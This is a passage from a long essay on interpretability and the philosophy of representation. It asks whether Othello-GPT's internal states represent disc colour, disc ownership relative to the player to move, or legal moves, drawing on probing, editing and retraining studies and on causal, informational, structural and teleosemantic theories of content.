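Some of these matches would occur by chance, because many errors leave the legal moves unchanged. For example, a network that output the board after d3 when the real move was c4 would get two squares wrong and every legal move right. The result would be stronger if the network's errors left the legal moves unchanged more often than an equal number of random errors would. This is plausible, since Rofin and colleagues found that probes decode the squares that affect legal moves more accurately than the others. Such a difference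 would show that the network represents some squares better than others, which is different from representing only a list of moves.

The transfer tests are better evidence for the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict, after each move, whether there were more black or white discs on the board, whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black had more discs along the edges. These are the transformer's accuracies:

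| Task | Untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| More black or white discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The legal moves in a position do not determine the answer to any of the three tasks. For example, a finished game has no legal moves, but either colour may have more discs. Pretraining improved accuracy on all three tasks in all five designs, so it must have given the networks something useful besides the current legal moves.

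These results also cast doubt on the probe's scores. Vafa and colleagues summarise each network by the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), report correlations of between 0.462 and 0.970 with transfer performance, and conclude that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better. But they omit the correlations' signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes, and on all three tasks a higher ratio goes with worse transfer. The untrained RNN, with a ratio of about 23, accounts for much of the largest correlation. Even among the other four designs, though, pretraining lowered the ratio in three and improved transfer in all four.

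### Similar boards can produce the same pattern

Suppose that a network stores the complete board, with one direction for each possible state of each square, as the linear probes of Lee and colleagues and others suggest. Fine-tuning it to answer 1 for one position then adjusts the weights on these directions. As a result, the network also answers 1 for other boards that have many squares in the same state, including boards it has never seen.

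A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Write the board as a list of 192 numbers, three per square, with a 1 for the square's actual state and 0 for the other two. Let the new task's output be 1 when a randomly weighted sum of these numbers is positive. If two boards differ on m squares, the angle θ between their lists and the chance of equal answers are

```
cos θ = 1 − m/64
P(equal answers) = 1 − θ/π
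```

The boards after d3 and c4 differ on two squares, so this readout gives the same output for both 92% of the time. Their D-IB would be only 0.16, although the readout has access to every square.

This problem is especially severe for the published test because all its positions come from orderings of the same ten moves, so any two boards can differ only on those ten squares and the four central ones. At m = 14, the model gives equal answers 79% of the time, for a D-IB of 0.43, lower than the overall score of any pretrained network in the study. Real fine-tuning should score higher than this model, because fitting 100 labels favours the squares that distinguish the examples. Still, a low D-IB is not evidence that the board is missing, because a score of 1 requires a network to treat any two different boards as unrelated, however similar they are.

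Similarity could also explain the gap between boards with the same legal moves and boards with different ones. Boards with the same legal moves have those squares empty, and usually have similar discs around them. They are also more likely to have the same player to move. When the player to move differs, most discs have opposite labels on the relative board, so a network that uses ownership would represent the two positions very differently. Vafa and colleagues did not control for these similarities.

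Their simpler test domain, in which an agent moves left and right along a line of five positions, has the same problem. The three inner positions have the same legal moves, and each end has a different set. Pairs of inner positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, while all other pairs average 2.3 steps. A network that merely confused nearby positions would therefore seem to group positions by legal moves.

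### Why the probe cannot separate colour from ownership

The published scores are the same for colour and ownership because the probe uses the board only to decide whether two positions are equal. A version that measured degrees of similarity could distinguish them. For example, the absolute boards after c4 and after "c4, c3" differ only on c3 and d4. The relative boards differ on five squares, because c3 is newly occupied and the discs on c4, e4, d5 and e5 change owner when the turn passes. A network that stores colours should therefore generalise labels from one move to the next more readily than one that stores ownership. The general form of the probe, which Vafa and colleagues use for planetary orbits, already allows for degrees of similarity.

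### The case for testing by retraining

Vafa and colleagues describe their subject as a learning algorithm and do not claim to measure what a fixed network contains. They argue that people use such networks mainly as a starting point for new tasks. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* makes the same argument more plainly, saying that a system needs a world model to adapt to any possible task. Vafa and colleagues also object that a standard probe cannot show which of the many readable quantities a network uses. Editing the network's internal board shows which ones it uses to predict the next move, but not which it would use on new tasks.

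*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a weak inductive bias. It defines a belief state as a summary of past tokens that is as good as the full list for predicting everything that follows. In Othello, a belief state would have to identify at least the future-equivalence class. Training on the next token does not guarantee that a transformer's final vector is such a summary, because later predictions can also draw on earlier tokens through attention. To encourage one, Teoh and colleagues also train the network to predict its own next vector from the current vector and the next token.

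Othello-GPT's board representation is easiest to read and edit before the last layer, whose output is mainly used to score legal moves. If fine-tuning adds its new output after the last layer, as is usual, the result may mostly reflect legal moves because they are the most prominent information there. Attaching the new output to a middle layer would test this.

### What fine-tuning may change

Retraining can alter the representation it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment of Vafa and colleagues, in which a transformer learned to predict the positions of planets and was then fine-tuned to predict the forces on them. A linear probe on the frozen network predicted forces that correlated at 0.91 with the true forces in 50 unfamiliar test sets. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The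 deeper layers had changed greatly, and information about speed and distance had become harder to read. The narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, may be part of the reason.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of supernova explosions, no frozen network encoded the gas's internal energy in a readable form, yet a fully fine-tuned one predicted it with a correlation of 0.71. Internò and colleagues infer that the network learned the task from scratch during fine-tuning.

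By contrast, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed to learn the physics. They attribute the failure partly to the network's input, which divides each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens with no built-in order. This explanation does not easily apply to Othello, which has only 60 move tokens.

Damage from fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the Othello scores either. If fine-tuning had gradually destroyed a board representation, the score should have fallen, but the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.585 after 10 training steps to 0.629 after 500. The more basic difference is that a linear probe on the frozen Othello-GPT, such as the one Garg trained, shows what information the network's vectors carry, while the inductive bias probe shows which features a learner relies on when 100 examples don't determine which ones to use.

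### A network that groups by legal moves and still has a map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, show that a preference for legal moves does not rule out a detailed world model. They studied a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. It represents each of 4,516 intersections by a direction, and the intersections fall into 104 groups according to which turns are legal there. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to its own group's average than to any other group's.

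The network nevertheless represents the intersections differently from one another. A simple decoder identified 99.6% of them with at least 90% accuracy. The researchers also edited the network's representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the next move led to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, it did in more than half of the trials.

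Beckmann and colleagues also compared legal moves with closeness on the map, a kind of control that the Othello study lacks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, clusters of similar directions matched legal moves at 0.574 and location at 0.192. Location still mattered among intersections with the same legal moves, since the closest pairs had more similar directions than the most distant ones (average cosine similarity 0.290 against 0.213). Distance alone therefore doesn't explain why this network groups intersections by legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that this grouping limits the damage from errors, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal moves will usually still choose a legal turn. They conclude that this bias "can coexist with real world modeling".

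### The control that would decide

None of these replies repeats the Othello test. The missing control is to compare pairs of boards that are equally similar but differ in whether they have the same legal moves. Two pairs from earlier examples show what this would involve:

| Pair of move lists | Squares on which the boards differ | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| "c4" and "d3" | c4, d3 | the same |
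| "c4, c3" and "d3, c3" | c4, d3 | different |

In both pairs, the move lists differ in one token, the same player is to move on both boards, and the boards differ on the same two squares. The linear model above predicts that the two boards in each pair will get the same answer 92% of the time. If pretrained networks, tested on many such pairs, also give matching answers equally often for both kinds, board similarity explains the published gap. If their answers match more often when the legal moves are the same, legal moves have an effect of their own.

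To interpret the result, it would help to run the same procedure on an untrained network and on a simple learner that receives the true board. The untrained network has not learned which moves are legal, so any gap it shows must come from the move lists. The simple learner would show how large a gap arises when no information is missing.

As the taxi network shows, even a clear effect of legal moves would not settle whether Othello-GPT represents the board. To show that it doesn't, a researcher would have to freeze the same pretrained network and find that no linear or nonlinear probe, at any layer, can tell who owns the discs that differ between boards with the same legal moves.

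## Deciding what fixes the target of a representation

Probing, editing and retraining measure how Othello-GPT's vectors vary with the game and with the network's predictions. A vector can vary with a disc's colour, its owner and the legal moves at once, so picking one of these as the target requires a further assumption about what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers have several rival theories of this, most developed for animal and human minds.

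### Vehicles, contents and errors

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for AI researchers, separates a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The essay points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction inside a network and sometimes a property of the input, such as fur in a picture.

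In Othello-GPT, the vehicle for the state of d5 is the vector's position along certain directions in the residual stream. Linear probes show that this position varies with whether the disc belongs to the player to move, in the same way on both players' turns. The content does not follow directly from this fact about the vehicle. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both measure temperature, and "mine" and "theirs" might likewise be an unfamiliar scale for measuring colours.

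The philosopher David Freeborn takes this view in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He treats the mine/theirs labels as a coordinate system for the same board that suits the task better than black and white. After a pass, converting ownership into colour also requires knowing whose turn it is, which Freeborn includes in the target of the representation.

Contents also differ in what would make them false. Take the endgame position from the discussion of passes, in which only a1 and h1 are empty and White moves because Black has had to pass. Suppose a network wrongly treated Black as the player to move and labelled all 62 discs accordingly. The number of things it had wrong would depend on what its states were about:

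| Target | What the network would have wrong |
|---|---|
| Owners | All 62 discs |
| Colours and the turn | Only the turn |
| Legal moves | Two squares, a1 and h1 |

The colours come out right because a disc's colour is the turn multiplied by its owner, b = p × r, and reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. We need a theory of content partly to determine which of these counts is correct.

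### Why structural fit is not enough

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, writes structural correspondence as a formula. If f assigns each internal vehicle v to a thing in the target domain, a relation V among vehicles corresponds to a relation H among those things when, for every pair of vehicles,

```
V(v_i, v_j)  if and only if  H(f(v_i), f(v_j))
```

This condition is easy to meet. Williams gives the example of a frog whose neural activity happens to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that several sets of things can share one structure, so the structure alone doesn't settle which of them a state refers to.

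The structure of Othello alone cannot determine whether a direction in Othello-GPT's activations represents c4 or f5. Rotating the board by 180 degrees swaps the two squares and leaves the starting position unchanged. Any pattern of neighbours, lines and legal moves that links a direction to c4 therefore also links it to f5, provided that the squares assigned to all other directions are rotated too. The direction is tied to c4 by a causal link, since playing the token c4 changes the activation vector along that direction.

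Colours have a similar symmetry. If every disc changed colour and White moved first, the same move lists would be legal. The lists therefore contain no information about which colour is which, and a network trained on them cannot distinguish black from white as colours. At most, one of its states could represent a disc as belonging to the player who moved first. So even an absolute board representation in this network would label discs by a player's role, though each player keeps that role for the whole game.

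### Information and ease of extraction

Information theories start from the idea that smoke carries information about fire. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the philosopher Fred Dretske required certainty: a state carries the information that something is so only if its probability, given the state, is 1. Others require only that the state make it more probable. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

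```
I(x, z) = H(z) − H(z | x)
```

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | x) is what remains once x is known. Since the move list m determines all three candidates, a vector x that preserves the list leaves no uncertainty about any of them, and

```
I(x, m) ≥ I(x, (b, p)) ≥ I(x, r) ≥ I(x, L)
```

All three candidates pass even Dretske's test. Choosing whatever carries the most information would not help either, because the list of moves played so far carries more than any of them. An information-based theory of representation therefore needs another criterion, and the obvious one is how easily the information can be extracted.

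*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, defends a version of this idea. They imagine a sceptic who compares the board in Othello-GPT to jet streams in a climate model, which an informed classifier could find in the model's numbers even though no variable stands for them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the whole board, so the network has organised this information in a simple format. Their reply works for ownership. By the same standard, though, colours are like the jet streams, since linear probes with colour labels do no better than a record of who placed each disc.

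Using a linear probe to decide what a network represents can be justified because the network's own neurons begin with weighted sums, so the probe measures what the next layer can use directly. But colour takes only one more step to compute. With the formula given earlier, which uses four hidden units per square, 256 of a layer's 2,048 neurons could compute the colour of every disc from its owner and the turn. If that extra step disqualifies colour, the argument for excluding it has to include a reason why the step matters.

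Ease of decoding also admits too many targets. Linear probes can read flips and legal moves as well, and they can even read the board in the one-layer network of Hazineh and colleagues, which has no later layer that could use it. If a theory based on information adds the premise that a state represents only what the next operation can read directly, it rules out colour but leaves several other targets. The natural way to narrow them down is to look at what later parts of the network do with the information, but a theory that does this is no longer only about information.

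### Causes and mistakes

Causal theories determine what a state represents by looking at what causes it. Their classic difficulty is explaining error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a state that usually responds to dogs but sometimes to a horse in poor light. A causal theory has to explain why this state represents dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses". The same problem arises in Othello-GPT, for example in positions where the A4 neuron wrongly pushes B4 towards "theirs". If a state represented whatever caused it, this could never count as a mistake.

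Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the philosopher Jerry Fodor's solution. A painted mule can trigger the concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it. Zebras would still trigger the concept even if painted mules did not, so the concept is about zebras.

Colour and ownership can be compared in the same way for Othello-GPT. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move doesn't change which discs belong to the player to move. It doesn't change the move list either, so the network's state cannot change. When the turn passes and a disc keeps its colour, the state for that disc reverses. The state's link to colour therefore depends on its link to ownership, but not the other way round.

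The best evidence against legal moves as the target is that the network trained on both Othello and DelFlank uses similar directions for discs under the two games' different rules. This suggests that the link to legal moves depends on the link to discs, so Fodor's premise about dependence favours the relative board. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against colour because it comes from a network other than Othello-GPT.

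### Structural fit that explains success

Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, in which Shea argues that a structural correspondence fixes content only if the system exploits it. To count as exploiting it, the system's later processing must respond to the internal structure, and that structure's match with the target must explain why the system succeeds at its task.

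A task is well defined only when it is clear what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people keep writing "Warsaw" for a while. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because its training rewards probable words rather than true ones. This problem doesn't arise for Othello-GPT. Every move in its training games is legal and all legal moves are equally likely, so predicting the next move well is the same as tracking the rules of the game.

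Artiga distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of using a structure. Someone who uses a map of Europe only to look up which dot stands for which city relies on individual vehicles (the dots), while someone who plans a route also relies on the distances between them. The weak sense includes very simple detectors, such as a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat is near.

Othello-GPT clearly meets the weak standard. Neuron 1393 combines the states of three squares, and it promotes the right move because those states match the squares' contents. The strong standard would require the network to use relations between its vehicles, such as the similarity between the directions for neighbouring squares. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that such relations represent nothing unless some operation in the network acts on them. Nobody has found an operation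 that acts on the similarity between square directions, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they did not test whether the network relies on the grid they found. The case for a board representation does not depend on meeting the strong standard.

To decide between rival correspondences, Williams proposes changing how closely the internal structure matches each one and measuring which change affects success more. A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues did nearly this with geography. When they pushed a language model's internal coordinates for a city away from the true ones, the model named the right country much less often. Pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams objects that the study scored answers by their truth instead of their probability, and that it tested no rival correspondence, such as one with the statistics of which place names occur together.

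The board edits on Othello-GPT show that later layers respond to the represented board. But the edits replace a correct board with a different one, and the predictions are scored against the new board. To test directly whether representing the real board correctly improves predictions, researchers could find positions where the middle layers have a disc wrong, correct it, and check whether predictions for the real game improve.

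Another edit could separate ownership from colour. It would reverse only the network's representation of whose turn it is, after the network has computed who owns each disc. Legal moves depend on ownership alone, so a network that works from ownership should predict the same moves as before, while one that works from colours and the turn should switch to the opponent's moves. Baldwin edited the turn after layer 1, early enough for the middle layers to recalculate ownership, so his result fits both possibilities.

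On present evidence, the match with the relative board explains success in the middle layers. This assumes that the explanation should begin where later components use the state. If it must also cite only differences that affect some prediction, the target covers fewer squares in late positions. When a1 is the last empty square, the owner of f5 can no longer affect any move, so representing it correctly explains no success. One possible reply is that the same direction mattered earlier in the game and in many other games, and that its content belongs to the direction in general, just as Artiga's map of Europe still represents Berlin when its owner is travelling to Madrid.

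### What training selected

In teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from its history. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes the versions by Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander as requiring the right history of selection and the right downstream use. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can replace natural selection, because gradient descent keeps weights that reduce prediction errors, and this gives the weights a function even though gradient descent doesn't work by random mutation.

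The way Othello-GPT is trained seems to favour legal moves as the target, because the training error depends on the board only through the set of legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz write that what a model distinguishes in its input is "wholly subservient" to what it must distinguish in its output. On that view, the network tracks discs only because tracking them improves its predictions.

A well-known puzzle about frogs and toads has the same form. They snap at small, dark, moving things, and this helps them survive because most of these things are flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report Neander's view that the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving because its function is to respond to such things. Williams reports that Shea describes the frog's task as catching flies or food, because that is what made snapping worthwhile. In Othello-GPT, the arrangement of discs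 corresponds to the small dark thing and the legal move to the food.

Even a theory that bases content on the benefit need not imply that the content is legal moves, because the state representing one disc has many uses. For Millikan, a state's content depends on its consumers, the parts of the system that use it, and on what must be true for that use to succeed. On average, a square's owner matters to 53 of the board's 960 flanking patterns. The disc must be "mine" in 15 of them, where it closes the line, and "theirs" in 38, where it is flanked. These patterns make different moves legal, but each gives the right answer only if the disc's owner is represented correctly.

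An intermediate state can have its own function. The heart evolved because it helped animals survive, but its function is to pump blood. Similarly, training can select a direction for tracking a disc's owner because legal moves depend on who owns which discs.

The training history also favours ownership over colour. Swapping the colours along with the turn would leave every training game, and so every prediction error, unchanged. A disc's colour therefore affected training only by determining whether the disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. These theories imply that the representation is about the board relative to the player to move, if a part can have its own function within the function of the whole. Otherwise, the only remaining target is the predicted moves.

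A network trained on championship games needs to do more than predict legal moves, because good players avoid many of them. Beckmann and Queloz point to Li and colleagues' maps of which squares most affect a network's top prediction. Unlike the maps for the network trained on random games, the championship network's maps include distant squares that don't affect whether the move is legal. A theory based on training history would allow the championship network's internal states to represent more about the position than what makes moves legal.

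History theories have the odd consequence that two identical systems can differ in what they represent. The philosophical example is Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance and has no past. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman would not immediately have settled contents. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce Othello-GPT's 25 million parameters, no probe, edit or other experiment on the resulting network could distinguish it from the trained one, but on these theories its states would at first represent nothing.

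### Targets that depend on the explanation

The philosopher Frances Egan takes a more pragmatic view. She holds that a computational explanation has to specify the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Describing the mechanism's states as being about particular things is a gloss, chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. On this view, the core account of neuron 1393 would be a weighted sum and a threshold. "D1 is theirs" would be a helpful gloss for explaining how the network finds a legal move, and "D1 is black" would be helpful for telling a spectator which disc matters.

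This resembles the suggestion by Nanda and colleagues that which features count as natural may depend on the observer, but they were discussing which variables are natural for describing the network's code. Egan's point would hold even if everyone agreed on those variables. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for legal moves only require distinguishing a player's own discs from the opponent's, which is a reason for preferring ownership that doesn't depend on the observer.

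Someone who accepts Egan's view can still call one gloss better than another for a given purpose. In the earlier example, the network wrongly treats Black as the player to move. Someone who describes this as one mistake about the turn might try to repair it by correcting the turn after the middle layers. If the later layers use ownership, the network would still miss a1 and h1 after that repair, but reversing the owners of all 62 discs would fix its predictions. In that case, "62 wrong owners" is the better description for the purpose of repair. On the pragmatic view, the target can therefore vary with the question, but the network's causal structure limits which answers to a given question are good.

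### What philosophers have written about Othello-GPT

Much of the literature assumes from the start that the representation is about the board. Li and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the "world" in Othello "consists of the current board position". Yuan and Søgaard included the board layout in the hypothesis they tested. Both choices are reasonable for designing an experiment, but a successful result then cannot show that the target is the board rather than something correlated with it.

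Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as a case study for several theories of representation and conclude that models playing such games represent board states. They aim to show that language models can satisfy these theories, and they do not compare disc ownership, disc colour and legal moves as rival targets. They are more cautious about calling these representations a world model, because the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language" in which some moves are grammatical and others are not.

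Beckmann and Queloz also take the target to be the board. They describe the mine/theirs labels as the board seen from a player's perspective and defend the representation with arguments from linearity, geometry and editing. These arguments support the claim that the network tracks the state of the game. A reader who accepts that claim but thinks the network's states are about legal moves would also need the evidence that the same disc has different effects in different surroundings.

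Freeborn comes closest to stating the choice, by listing the legal next moves and the state of the board as separate properties that a network might understand. But treating ownership and disc colour as two coordinate systems makes choosing between them a matter of format.

Yetman asks whether language models represent anything and leaves open what they represent. For Yetman, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman illustrates the last two conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but does not represent the ink, because nothing its user does with it concerns ink.

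In Othello-GPT, disc colour is like the ink, because the network's predictions respond to colour only as part of ownership. Ownership and legal moves both seem to meet the four conditions, and the conditions allow a network to represent both.

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that Othello-GPT has a board representation. Wu compares two systems that have the same map of six places and answer every question about routes equally well. Both then receive reports on all 15 possible connections in a new environment, but only one system can turn the reports into a new map. So using one map perfectly doesn't show that a system can make another. Wu applies this to the AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that Othello-GPT is evidence that language models build world models. The evidence supports that claim for this game, but it doesn't show that the trained network could work out the rules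 of a different game.

By the same reasoning, a network could do poorly in the retraining experiments and still have a representation whose target is the board.

### Who "mine" refers to

Lee and colleagues call the mine/theirs labels "egocentric", a term from research on spatial perception. In an egocentric, or self-centred, frame of reference, a door might be two metres to my left, and its position changes when I turn round. In a world-centred frame, the door is on the north wall wherever I stand. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, work more like the world-centred frame, because each is most active when the rat is in a particular place.

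The labels in Othello-GPT behave like a self-centred frame in that they all change when the point of view changes, even for discs that stay as they are. But Othello-GPT predicts both Black's and White's moves and has no side of its own, so "mine" means "belonging to the side to move". Lee and colleagues' names for the two labels, CURRENT and OPPONENT, are therefore less misleading than "mine" and "theirs".

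A different training task could show whether a network's disc labels refer to the side to move or to the network's own side. Suppose a network had to win games as one side, chosen at random for each game, and also predict its opponent's replies. "My discs" and "the discs of the side to move" would be the same on its own turns and opposite on its opponent's. Labels that still reversed every turn would refer to the side to move, while labels that stayed fixed throughout each game would refer to the network's own side, which would be closer to a fully egocentric representation. The network would have to play both colours across games, because if it only played Black, fixed labels could refer to black discs rather than its own.

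The role could also follow turn parity instead of the actual side to move, but neither reading involves a self.

### Whether there is a board to represent

A program generated the training games by keeping a record of 64 squares in computer memory, so no physical board was involved. The network received only the moves. This raises a small-scale version of a doubt that Williams discusses about language models, which is that a system that has processed only text may be able to represent only text.

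One answer is that the program's record caused the moves, so a causal chain runs from that record, which is a kind of board, to the network. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about cats, which affect language models through the text people write about them. But the chain doesn't explain what the network represents when a researcher types in a new list of moves, because the network computes a board for that game even though there may be no program keeping one.

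Two people who play without a board by calling out their moves are in the same situation. They can disagree about whether d4 is black, and one of them will be right, because the moves and the rules determine the position. The position is an abstract object, like a number. Freeborn accepts abstract targets and treats arithmetic modulo 113 as the target of another small network. Abstract targets are more difficult for theories that require a target to cause the state that represents it than for theories based on structure and use.

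The doubt isn't a reason to prefer legal moves to the board, because the legality of a move is as abstract as the owner of a disc, and only the tokens are more concrete. Describing Othello as a language doesn't remove the board either, because a grammar can have hidden states, and in Othello the hidden state is the position. Similarly, in natural language, whether a verb should be singular or plural depends on the number of its subject, which may be many words away, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that language models represent grammatical number.

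### Different targets in different layers

Most of these theories assign content to a particular state with a particular use, and Othello-GPT has many such states. Mallory argues against looking for a single vehicle or format in a neural network, since one network can contain several. The brain has several too, and natural language combines words that refer to objects with sentences that can be true or false. If content depends on use, Othello-GPT's components can have different targets:

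| Vehicle | What uses it | Likely target |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer signals that a token has appeared | Neurons that check whether a square is free | Which squares are occupied |
| Ownership directions in the middle layers | Neurons such as 1393, and attention heads at later moves | The relative board |
| Activity of a neuron such as 1393 | The output layer | Whether a move is legal along one line |
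| Scores after the last layer | The softmax function, and during training the prediction error | How probable each next move is |

The relative board and the legal moves both appear in this list, at different stages of one computation, so calling either one "the" target of Othello-GPT leaves out the other. This does not make disc colour a target too, since no known component uses colour independently of ownership.

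The last row also qualifies the claim that the final layer represents legal moves. Training rewards the network for predicting probable moves, which in random games are the legal ones. In championship games, a terrible move is legal but very unlikely, so a well-trained network should give it a low score. If a researcher has the network play its highest-scoring move, the scores could count as instructions instead of descriptions, a distinction Yetman takes from Millikan.
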